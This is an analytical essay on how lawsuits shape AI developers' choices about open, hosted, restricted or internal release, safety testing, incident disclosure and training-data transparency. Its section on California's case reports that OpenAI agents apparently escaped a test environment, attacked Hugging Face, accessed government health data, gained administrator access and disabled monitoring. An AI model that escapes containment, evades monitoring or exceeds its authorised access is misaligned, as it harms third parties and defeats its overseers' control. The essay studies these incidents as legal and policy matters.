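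No court appears to have held an open-weight developer liable for harm done by a downstream user. This may be because few victims have sued, since they would first have to identify the model involved, so the lack of such a ruling does not show that a suit would fail.

### Does uncertainty hurt open developers most?

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that unclear liability particularly disadvantages open developers. A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, change it and suspend users. Once a company publishes the weights, it can see little or nothing of how people use them, and it may be unable to withdraw the model if someone discovers a dangerous capability. Legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what reasonable care requires, and existing practice comes mainly from companies that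 keep their weights private. A court could therefore judge an open developer by precautions it cannot take.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma say in *Untangling AI Openness* that California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties after release that no developer of open-weight frontier models could meet, because nobody can patch or police every copy. If a court decided that reasonable care included the same duties, every open release of a frontier model would be negligent.

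The number of modified models adds to the uncertainty, because the original developer cannot inspect them all. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, developers had shared more than 140,000 models derived from Meta's Llama and 160,000 derived from Alibaba's Qwen.

One answer is to divide responsibility according to control. The founder of Drupal, a widely used open-source program for running websites, defends this principle in *Responsibility follows control*, a post on his blog, dri.es. In his view, a model's developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to release. A company that builds a product on the model is responsible for what data and tools the product can use, and whether a person must approve its actions. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse. If someone runs a fraudulent website on Drupal, the Drupal project is not at fault, but it must handle reports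 of security flaws responsibly.

The principle fits the Florida ruling, which based the duty of care on the defendants' ability to control the risk. Read literally, it could favour open developers, who have no control over a model once others have downloaded it. But they had control when they decided to publish the model, and a court could find that it was careless to give up that control. The founder of Drupal accepts that the release of a very dangerous model might be the last chance to prevent the harm.

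The legal scholar Bryan Choi is more sceptical of special treatment. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi 2026) traces the idea of immunity for open developers to an old, now discredited doctrine that protected charities from suits. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi 2025) compares open-source code with donated food and blood. At common law, a donor's charitable motive did not affect liability, though legislatures later gave donors limited protection. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson 2025) likewise argues that open and proprietary models should meet the same standards, except for a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. The European Union is more generous to free software supplied outside commercial activity.

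Choi has a good answer to a demand for immunity, but the AI Frontiers commentary argues that the same standard may burden open developers more. Both can be right, because how heavily liability falls on open weights depends on which precautions courts expect. A duty to test a model before release burdens open and closed developers about equally, whereas a duty to monitor it afterwards could make open release impossible. The commentary is mostly about statutes and proposed laws, and it gives no example of an open-weight developer that has lost a suit over someone else's misuse.

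Open-source software has also long avoided such suits. Choi attributes this partly to licence terms and partly to the difficulty of suing unpaid and often anonymous contributors scattered across many projects. These obstacles would protect a frontier developer much less, because it is easy to identify and locate, it has a great deal of money, and a licence does not bind a victim who never agreed to it.

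### Restricted access

A developer that chooses its customers can exclude many of the people involved in the current suits, such as children and anonymous users in a mental-health crisis. A bank or a software company is less likely to be harmed by a conversation with a model. It can also sign a contract that limits what it can claim from the developer and requires it to reimburse the developer if its own employees misuse the model.

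The remaining victims are mainly outsiders, whom the contract does not bind. A customer might use the model to attack them, or a thief might steal it from the customer and do the same. If the customer paid for access, product liability may still apply. But a developer may also give a model to an outside organisation for testing. Ramakrishnan imagines that a malicious employee of the testing organisation, whom proper checks by the developer would have exposed, steals the model and uses it to hurt people. Without a sale, the victims cannot use product liability, but they can sue the developer for negligence.

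Careless delivery of a model could also expose its developer to suits. OpenAI staff once brought a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards. If a developer handled such a transfer carelessly and a foreign power intercepted the model, people harmed as a result could have a negligence claim.

A suit over restricted access would probably turn on how carefully the developer chose and supervised its customers. American courts have held that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a driving licence. An AI developer might find it harder to argue that it had no duty to check its customers, because if it restricted the model for being dangerous, it could hardly claim that misuse by an unsuitable customer was unforeseeable. But its records of whom it approved and why could help it show that it had been careful.

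### Internal deployment

A model deployed only internally has no outside users to harm. Developers use unreleased models to speed up their own research and to test and monitor other models. Outsiders may still be harmed if a model escapes, somebody steals the weights, or the company uses the model to deal with the public.

Product liability fits these cases poorly because it applies to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a defective product. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer uses an unreleased model as a sales agent on internet message boards. The model encourages a man's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the man attacks the brother. The developer has not distributed the model, so the brother has no product liability claim. But he can sue for negligence, because people and companies ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates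 a risk of physical injury.

Courts could extend product liability to internal use, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would cause other problems. The doctrine makes everyone in the chain of distribution liable for a defect. If it no longer required commercial distribution, a hobbyist who put a free app online might be liable for defects in the open model it used.

Negligence also covers poor security. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Florida recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Ramakrishnan argues by analogy that a developer could be liable if it stored a dangerous model carelessly and an insider stole the model and used it to kill people.

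The victim's main difficulty is proving what the developer did wrong, since the relevant decisions and records are all internal. Ramakrishnan would make this easier by letting a jury infer that the developer had been careless, even without further evidence, if its model did something closely resembling a crime.

Internal deployment reduces the number of people likely to sue a developer, but it leaves the developer with few of the usual defences against those who do. The victim has signed no contract with the developer. Unless the model was stolen, no outsider has misused or altered it. Without outside users, the developer cannot invoke users' right to receive speech. Section 230 also has little to do with an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, as in California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face.

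### Which change reduces exposure most

The law gives developers only a weak and uncertain reason to move from open weights to hosted access. Hosting lets them prevent more harm, but it also makes them easier to sue, because it brings them more clearly within product liability and leaves records of use. The reason is stronger for a model that could help someone kill many people, since a court would be more likely to find that publishing the weights was careless.

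The law gives a developer a clearer incentive to move from hosted to restricted access than to internal deployment. With restricted access, the developer can exclude the users most likely to come to harm, get contractual protection from the rest, and still earn money from the model. If restricting access in the worked example reduced expected harm from 20 to 5, a fully liable firm would give up as much as 15 in profit to do it. Internal deployment would cost the firm 30 in profit and could save it at most 20 in damages.

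Using a model only internally probably does the most to reduce a developer's exposure to suits over ordinary consumer harms, but for most models that would not be worth the lost sales. Liability is therefore more likely to keep a powerful model from the general public than from large business customers. Small firms and independent researchers could also lose access, because vetting them may cost the developer more than they would pay.

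### Developers outside the courts' reach

A court can put this pressure only on a defendant over which it has personal jurisdiction, the power to make a judgment that binds that defendant. The Florida district court explained that both state law and the constitutional guarantee of due process must allow a suit against a defendant from outside Florida. Even Character Technologies' founders contested the court's jurisdiction over them. Garcia accepted that the court did not have jurisdiction over them in the ordinary way, but argued that they and the company were in effect the same. The court gave her time to look for evidence.

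A Chinese developer that sold subscriptions in Florida would probably have enough connection with the state to be sued there. A developer that only posted weights online for anyone to download would have a better chance of getting such a suit dismissed. If it had no assets in the United States, a plaintiff who won would also have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

An American company that builds a product on foreign weights can still be sued. Product liability covers distributors as well as manufacturers. Ramakrishnan notes that one reason courts give for this is that the distributor may be the only company in the chain that the victim can realistically sue. An American firm selling a chatbot based on a Chinese model could therefore have to pay for harm caused by the model's defects. That might discourage businesses from using foreign weights, but it would not stop individuals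 from downloading them. If lawsuits led American developers to stop publishing weights, Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs.

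## How lawsuits affect what developers investigate and disclose

The threat of lawsuits can lead a developer to do less to investigate a model's dangers, or to tell outsiders less of what it finds, while it keeps selling the model. Either way, the public has less information about a model it can still use. But lawsuits can also increase disclosure by forcing a company to hand over records that it would never have published.

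### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Knowing about a risk can cost a developer money in court. If a test shows that a chatbot encourages suicidal users, its developer can no longer claim that such a death was unforeseeable. If managers released the chatbot despite employees' warnings about the fault, a jury may find them reckless and award punitive damages. Florida's attorney general, for instance, accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Publishing an incident report may also help injured people identify whom to sue.

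Ramakrishnan argues that companies with dangerous products often have a reason not to test them even when nobody threatens to sue, since bad results put off customers and attract scrutiny. The prospect of a lawsuit makes that reason stronger. A company can offer a long record of testing as proof of reasonable care, but a plaintiff may use the same record to help prove that the product causes harm and that the company knew it. Lawyers know this problem from toxic-substance litigation.

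He expects it to be worse for AI. Regulators can order makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test their products or report hazards, which partly offsets the fear of lawsuits. He says AI developers face no comparable regime. That is slightly too strong, since he also cites recent California and New York statutes that require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols. But those statutes deal with catastrophes, while most of the suits for compensation concern one death or a few.

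The public also depends unusually heavily on AI developers for information about risk. A university needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, whereas it can test a solvent that the manufacturer has neglected to study. Some of the worst dangers, such as models evading human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood.

Liability can lead developers to investigate more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a fault that would do $100 million of harm. Without evidence from inside the company, the victims would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a lawsuit, so the developer would expect to pay $3 million on average. A test that would reveal the fault costs $1 million, and a repair costs $10 million. Testing, and repairing the fault if there is one, therefore costs $2 million on average, so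 the developer runs the test. A developer that nobody could sue would have no financial reason to run it.

Now suppose that nobody knows how to repair the fault, and that the developer would release the model anyway because the profit is too large to give up. The test result would raise the victims' chance of winning to 90 per cent, so the developer would expect to pay $9 million in damages instead of $3 million, plus $1 million for the test. It will run the test only if the result is worth more than $7 million for some other purpose, such as research. Without liability, the result would have to be worth only $1 million.

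The incentive not to investigate is therefore strongest for dangers that nobody can fix, which probably include some of those that worry Ramakrishnan most. In making this argument about incentives, however, he cites no AI developer that has cut back its testing for fear of lawsuits, and he warns against assuming that these companies act only out of narrow self-interest.

### How the liability rule changes the incentive

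Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would at best partly solve the problem. Victims could win without proving what the developer knew, but proof that it knew about a danger would still support punitive damages and would probably lead juries to award more for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish both kinds of award, but compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to take care.

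Strict liability also gives a developer more to lose from any test, usage log or incident report that connects its model to an injury. If a study shows that a model's advice probably led to a poisoning, a developer that took reasonable care could accept the study and still win under negligence, but under strict liability the study might decide the case. Ramakrishnan concludes that each rule is worse than the other in one respect and that no form of compensation avoids the problem entirely.

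The liability rule also affects how hard plaintiffs look for information. Under strict liability, a victim can win without finding out which safeguards the company rejected or what its staff said about them. Under negligence, those facts are usually central. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private lawyers' investigations directly helped start car recalls. If AI litigation works the same way, a negligence rule could reveal more about how developers manage risk. But Ramakrishnan doubts the difference would be large, because evidence of serious misconduct raises damages, which gives plaintiffs a reason to look for it even when they could win without it.

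### What plaintiffs and states can demand

In discovery, a plaintiff suing over a chatbot can ask for test results, messages from safety staff and records of the decision to release the model, and can question executives under oath. State attorneys general can issue investigative subpoenas for documents before they decide whether to sue. In 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged, how ChatGPT treats minors, and the chatbot's sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear (eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI says it is cooperating.

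Courts can also stop a company from discarding evidence. In a copyright suit, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, over the company's privacy objections. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag "absolutely" expects similar requests in suits over harmful chatbots. He says the purpose would be to let the other side analyse the conversations, not to publish them.

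If a company destroys records when it should expect a lawsuit, an American judge may, in serious cases, tell the jury to assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case. Because this penalty applies only to records that existed, it makes deleting a bad test result risky but gives the company no reason to run the test. Another rule, such as a penalty for failing to investigate, has to provide that reason.

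Negligence law already gives developers some reason to test their models, because a plaintiff can argue that a reasonable developer would have tested more thoroughly. For example, Ramakrishnan recounts that the Raines, in their suit over their son's death, allege that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. They say this "compressed months of planned safety evaluation into just one week", and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Several later suits repeat these allegations, and one, by First County Bank, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

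OpenAI's answer to the Raines' lawsuit shows why a developer would want a record of testing. The company says it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including tests that covered users' mental health, that the model passed, and that it published the results in a safety scorecard. A developer that had avoided testing could not make this defense.

The Raines made the allegation about the launch date in the complaint that began their case, before discovery required OpenAI to give them any documents. So far, the suit has added a public accusation that the company must answer under court rules. Discovery could produce the schedules and messages that would confirm or refute it. But the prospect of discovery may also lead managers to discourage safety staff from putting objections in writing.

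Discovery can burden a company's critics too. During its legal dispute with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, two small advocacy groups that had criticised its restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI asked Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, for his communications with lawmakers and former OpenAI employees about a California transparency bill. Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether competitors had ties to the groups. Whatever the motive, answering subpoenas leaves a group with less time and money for investigating AI companies.

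### What stays private

Attorney–client privilege protects a company's confidential communications with its lawyers when it is seeking legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for an expected lawsuit. These rules give a company a reason to have its lawyers commission any investigation of an accident, although they don't make the underlying facts secret. Reports commissioned this way are not always protected. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

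Judges also issue protective orders, which let companies mark documents as confidential so that only the other side's lawyers and experts can read them. Companies often ask for these orders to protect trade secrets, and a frontier developer can claim that much of its research qualifies. A judge refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs sealed, but chat logs reveal far less about how OpenAI builds its models than its internal documents would.

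Settlements limit disclosure further. Rachael Myrow, a journalist who covers several cases against Silicon Valley companies, says court cases can show what happens behind the scenes, but only if the parties do not settle before trial (Detrow and Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Google and Character.AI, for example, settled with Megan Garcia before her case went to trial. A company with damaging documents has good reason to pay more for an early settlement, so the cases that would reveal the most may be the least likely to go to trial.

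Even a plaintiff who obtains the right documents needs an expert to explain them to a jury. Ramakrishnan points out that most of the relevant experts work inside the companies or are closely connected to them. Former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and some of these founders probably still own shares in their former employers. The organisations also rely on developers to give them access to models voluntarily, and an expert who testified for a plaintiff might put that access at risk.

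### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face tests several of these arguments. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in what was supposed to be an isolated environment (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). AI agents running on the models escaped, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

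OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. According to The Vanguard, the company says it has since published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent report, and notified the organisations affected. On 16 September it adopted a policy of disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Later that month it disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

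California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. At the end of the month, he subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the attack and other incidents (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued about seven weeks later.

The state's two legal claims are that unsafe testing created a public nuisance and that OpenAI broke the unfair-competition law, partly by misleading people about its safeguards. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state says that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping.

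The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but he says it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state's examples include attacks on databases of computer code, unauthorised access to foreign government health data, and an attack on OpenAI's own systems that gave agents administrator-level access. The incidents that the state, OpenAI or the press has described individually appear to be only a fraction of the total.

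That gap is hard to interpret without the details. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, that they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have been trivial. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Detrow and Myrow report that the state disagrees, citing an OpenAI agent's intrusion in June into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

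The California Attorney General says that OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief investigators several times without handing over its internal records.

### Does the suit punish disclosure?

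California alleges that OpenAI had deficient safety procedures, disregarded public safety, tested a dangerous product without oversight, and misled the public (Anews' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026)). These allegations do not include publishing an incident report. Even so, a developer could reduce its risk of being accused of misleading the public by saying less about its safeguards, because it would have fewer public promises to break.

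Much of the evidence in California's lawsuit comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. The state cites an early October report in which the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's finding, published about a month later, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had long warned about AI cyberattacks. Bonta repeated the company's admission about the 80 incidents when he announced the suit. Other developers' lawyers would have good reason to worry more about future incident reports.

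Alabama's investigation shows how a published account can guide a demand for documents. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena (2026) defined the incident partly as everything described in an OpenAI blog post and a Hugging Face technical timeline. But the definition also covers other incidents that July involving unauthorised activity by OpenAI's models, and the state asked for all potentially relevant documents, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Publishing less would therefore not have excluded the other material from the state's demand.

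Whether a developer can keep an incident quiet depends on who else knows about it. OpenAI could not have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face discovered it first. But if OpenAI had not disclosed that agents could disable its monitoring, outsiders might never have learned of it. The suit therefore gives developers the most reason to keep quiet about failures that happen entirely in-house. Other developers may badly need to hear about those failures, because their own systems could have the same weakness.

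So far, legal pressure has not stopped OpenAI from publishing. After California opened its investigation, the company published both of the reports that the state now quotes. It may have hoped to look cooperative, or expected the facts to come out anyway, but either motive would mean that legal pressure was encouraging disclosure. A better test will be whether OpenAI keeps publishing such reports now that a state has used them in court, but the suit is too recent to tell.

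The case could also affect which tests developers run. The California Attorney General objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its experimental models. Testers sometimes need to do this, for example to find out what a criminal who removed the safeguards could do with a model. If a court found the practice careless in itself, developers would have a reason to run fewer such tests. The state's stronger argument is that the testing environment was flawed and that nobody was watching it properly. A ruling on that ground would make dangerous tests more expensive, which is reasonable when the alternative is an attack on another company.

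OpenAI says that California has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The claim has some merit. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from the four nonprofits' separate suit against five developers, also describes incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But an attack by hundreds of agents on another company is reason enough for the state to start with OpenAI, whether or not OpenAI had been more open than its rivals.

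The money at stake may matter less than the records the case could produce. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is negligible for OpenAI. A court could count misleading statements separately and reach a much larger sum, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees more useful results in an order to monitor agents better and a fuller account of the attack through discovery (Detrow and Myrow). If the case reaches discovery, the public may learn more than OpenAI chose to publish, though a settlement or protective order could keep much of it private.

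### The experience of Meta

Social-media litigation began earlier than AI litigation and offers some evidence about how a company's research changes once outsiders use it against the company. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee of Facebook (now Meta), leaked internal studies of the company's products. According to one presentation, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. When California and dozens of other states sued Meta in 2023, they used internal research to argue that the company knew about harms that it played down in public. In October 2025 the California Attorney General also accused social-media companies generally of knowing about the link between heavy use and poor mental health but not telling consumers. The states that sued Meta would have had less evidence to cite if the company had never studied its teenage users.

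Some evidence suggests that Meta then became more careful about what it studied. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. The following month, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use attorney–client privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit what they reported about harm to teenagers. Privilege does not cover advice that helps a client commit a crime or fraud. Meta called the messages routine legal discussions and said it had not deleted any findings.

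If the former researchers are right, legal risk affected which questions Meta's staff could ask and what they could write down, even if the company still approved many studies. But Haugen's leak came before the states' suit, and the bad publicity from it might have made Meta cautious even without litigation. The ruling in Washington also shows that hiding research can hurt a company in court, since a lawyer's advice to limit a study may become evidence that the company knew what it would find.

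Legal risk is more likely to reduce research on how models affect users than research on their capabilities. A company could stop studying how its chatbot affects lonely teenagers without making the model any less capable. But it could hardly stop testing how well the model writes code or finds security flaws, because customers pay for those abilities.

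## Copyright suits and the disclosure of training data

Programmers, artists, authors and publishers have been suing AI developers over copyright since November 2022, so these suits provide a longer record of how developers respond to litigation than injury suits do. Most of them allege that a developer copied the plaintiffs' work to train its model, so a developer that lists its training data may give the plaintiffs their main evidence. Training data rarely matters in injury suits, which concern harm that a model allegedly caused.

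Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model named seven sources of training data and the share that came from each. The books came partly from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated titles. That July, the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta, citing the paper as evidence that the company had copied their work. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 was vaguer. It named two collections, Books1 and Books2, and gave their sizes but did not explain what they contained. Authors who sued OpenAI in June 2023 used those sizes to argue that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, which they said only pirate sites could have supplied.

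Explaining a decision about data can be risky too. OpenAI has deleted datasets of pirated books, and the authors suing it want to know why. In a ruling quoted in *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang pointed out that a court can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. A lawyer for the authors said OpenAI could be in trouble if it had stopped using the datasets because of legal risk.

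### From lists of sources to general descriptions

Before the suits, some developers published their training data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released a large collection of text called the Pile in 2020. EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman, recalls in VentureBeat's *One of the world's largest AI training datasets* that only one other large public collection, C4, existed at the time. The Pile became a standard resource for other developers, but it included Books3, and pressure from rightsholders later forced it offline, according to Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*.

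OpenAI stopped describing its training data before any author sued it. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Meta stopped naming its sources in its July 2023 paper on Llama 2, which referred only to a new mix of publicly available data. The paper appeared 11 days after Silverman's suit, which fits the theory that lawsuits cause secrecy, but Meta may have decided much earlier to stop naming sources.

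Once sued, developers described their data in ways that helped their defence. Law360's *AI Models' Link to Nonprofit Data Raises Fair Use Question* reports that Anthropic, which music publishers had sued over 500 songs, called them a tiny fraction of data "broadly assembled from the publicly available Internet". OpenAI made a similar claim about articles from The New York Times, which had sued it in December 2023. Outsiders learned very little from these statements about what else was in the data.

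### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic record of what developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile it, giving each company a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, has 20 indicators on training data. Twelve concern how the developer acquired the data, including its five largest sources of licensed data and what it paid for them. Three concern how it processed the data, and five cover properties such as size, languages and whether anyone outside the company has direct access.

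| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' reports to the researchers |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, the researchers' own searches for six |

The averages are weak evidence of the effect of lawsuits. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies add new information in their reports, and in 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The rankings are more informative. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second-to-last in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. Copyright owners have sued both companies, but they have also sued Anthropic and Google,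 which lost only 5 and 6 points. Being sued therefore does not predict very well how far a company's score will fall.

### Legal risk, competition or safety?

Copyright suits are probably not the main reason for developers' secrecy, because developers also withhold information that has little to do with copyright. Wan and colleagues find that companies are very secretive about how much computing power they used, as well as about their training data. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. These figures would not help a novelist sue, but the computing figures could help a competitor. Competition probably explains much of the secrecy about data as well, since competitors could cheaply copy a choice of data that was expensive to discover.

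OpenAI has given this explanation itself. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI considered training data a kind of technology and withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material. Safety seems a weaker reason for keeping data private. A criminal gains little from knowing that a model was trained on newspapers, although details of how a developer filtered out dangerous biological information might be useful.

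The most direct evidence that legal risk reduces disclosure comes from EleutherAI. Its paper *The Common Pile v0.1* claims that the suits have "drastically decreased" companies' transparency without meaningfully changing where they get their data. According to *EleutherAI releases massive AI training dataset of licensed and open domain text*, Biderman wrote that researchers at some companies blamed lawsuits for being unable to release work on data. She doesn't name the companies, and EleutherAI was promoting a new open dataset at the time. Still, her account comes closer than the index does to showing that legal risk changed a decision. Mozilla, which worked with EleutherAI on open datasets, thinks competition and legal risk together explain why developers now almost never share or even describe their main training data.

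Public statements by the companies cannot settle whether lawsuits make them more secretive. A developer that admitted hiding its sources for fear of lawsuits would give plaintiffs evidence that it knew it might be infringing. OpenAI mentioned only competition and safety, but for this reason its omission of legal risk is weak evidence that legal risk played no part.

The order of events is also ambiguous, because companies can anticipate lawsuits. In May 2022, OpenAI began Project Giraffe, an internal project to stop its models from reproducing text they had learned. That was six months before the first suit over its training data and more than a year before the first suit by authors. OpenAI may have stayed silent about GPT-4's data because it expected to be sued.

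A better test would be whether developers disclose more once the legal danger has passed. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training their models was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission. The index published that December still ranked training data among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. But higher courts could disagree, and other cases continue. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers in the largest case are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works, and that the US government supports the company's fair-use defence. The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* reports that no ruling is expected before 2027. If developers win on appeal and still refuse to name their sources, fear of copyright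 suits will look like a minor cause of their secrecy. For now, the suits probably sped up a retreat from disclosure that competition had already begun, and they probably mattered most for pirated books.

### What plaintiffs have uncovered

Lawsuits have also revealed facts about training data that no developer had volunteered. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by authors, the judge said in a June 2025 ruling that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and that it had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. The judge held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

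Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Scott reports in *The AI Legal Bill Is Coming Due* that a court has given final approval, and that authors and publishers have claimed payment for more than 440,000 books, over 91 per cent of those eligible. At the maximum damages of $150,000 per work, Anthropic could have owed about $72 billion, which helps explain why it settled.

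Anthropic would have been liable for downloading the books even if it had never released a model, so that kind of liability gives a developer no reason to withhold access. Other copyright claims depend on release. A chatbot that reproduces news articles may infringe copyright each time it does so, and may draw readers away from the newspaper. Publishing the weights also lets anyone test how much of a book the model has memorised. But the simplest precaution for a developer worried about its data is not to disclose where the data came from.

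Much of what plaintiffs obtain never reaches the public. OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers inspect its training data only on laptops it provided, in a single room in San Francisco. The newspapers also requested 120 million ChatGPT conversations to see how often it repeated their articles. OpenAI offered 20 million, then tried to hand over only those that matched keyword searches, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that producing all 20 million would be a disproportionate invasion of its users' privacy. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

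By then, OpenAI had delivered a version with more than 19 billion redactions, which Wang called unusable. It supplied a more readable one a week before evidence gathering ended. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations and parts of its president Greg Brockman's journal (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). OpenAI removes personal details from the conversations it hands over and restricts what the newspapers can copy, so the lawyers learn much more from these orders than the public does.

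The public learned more in September 2026, when the court unsealed parts of the newspapers' filings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had written that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive" and an "existential threat" to publishers (Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*). Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, had predicted that millions of people would consider the use of their work a theft. Microsoft replied that this was one employee's opinion. Most of these revelations concern executives' views of the news business rather than the training data, though the newspapers also claim that OpenAI used more than 10 million of their articles, nearly a third of them from The New York Times. The underlying documents remain sealed or redacted at the companies' request, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called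 AI scraping 'the largest theft of labor'*.

### Did OpenAI delete the results of its own searches?

Scott also reports that OpenAI used Project Giraffe to search 78 million ChatGPT conversations for copied text and then allegedly deleted the results. If true, this would be a serious example of a company destroying its own research because of a lawsuit.

In a motion of 9 July 2026, The New York Times and the other publishers suing OpenAI say the company told the court for two years that it could not search its training data or chat logs for their articles, although it had already done so (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also accuse it of deleting billions of ChatGPT conversations or compressing them so that nobody could search them. Some of the deletions allegedly came after Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve such records. The "output logs" in the motion are these users' conversations.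 In the public version of the motion, which is heavily redacted, the publishers do not allege that OpenAI deleted the results of its own searches.

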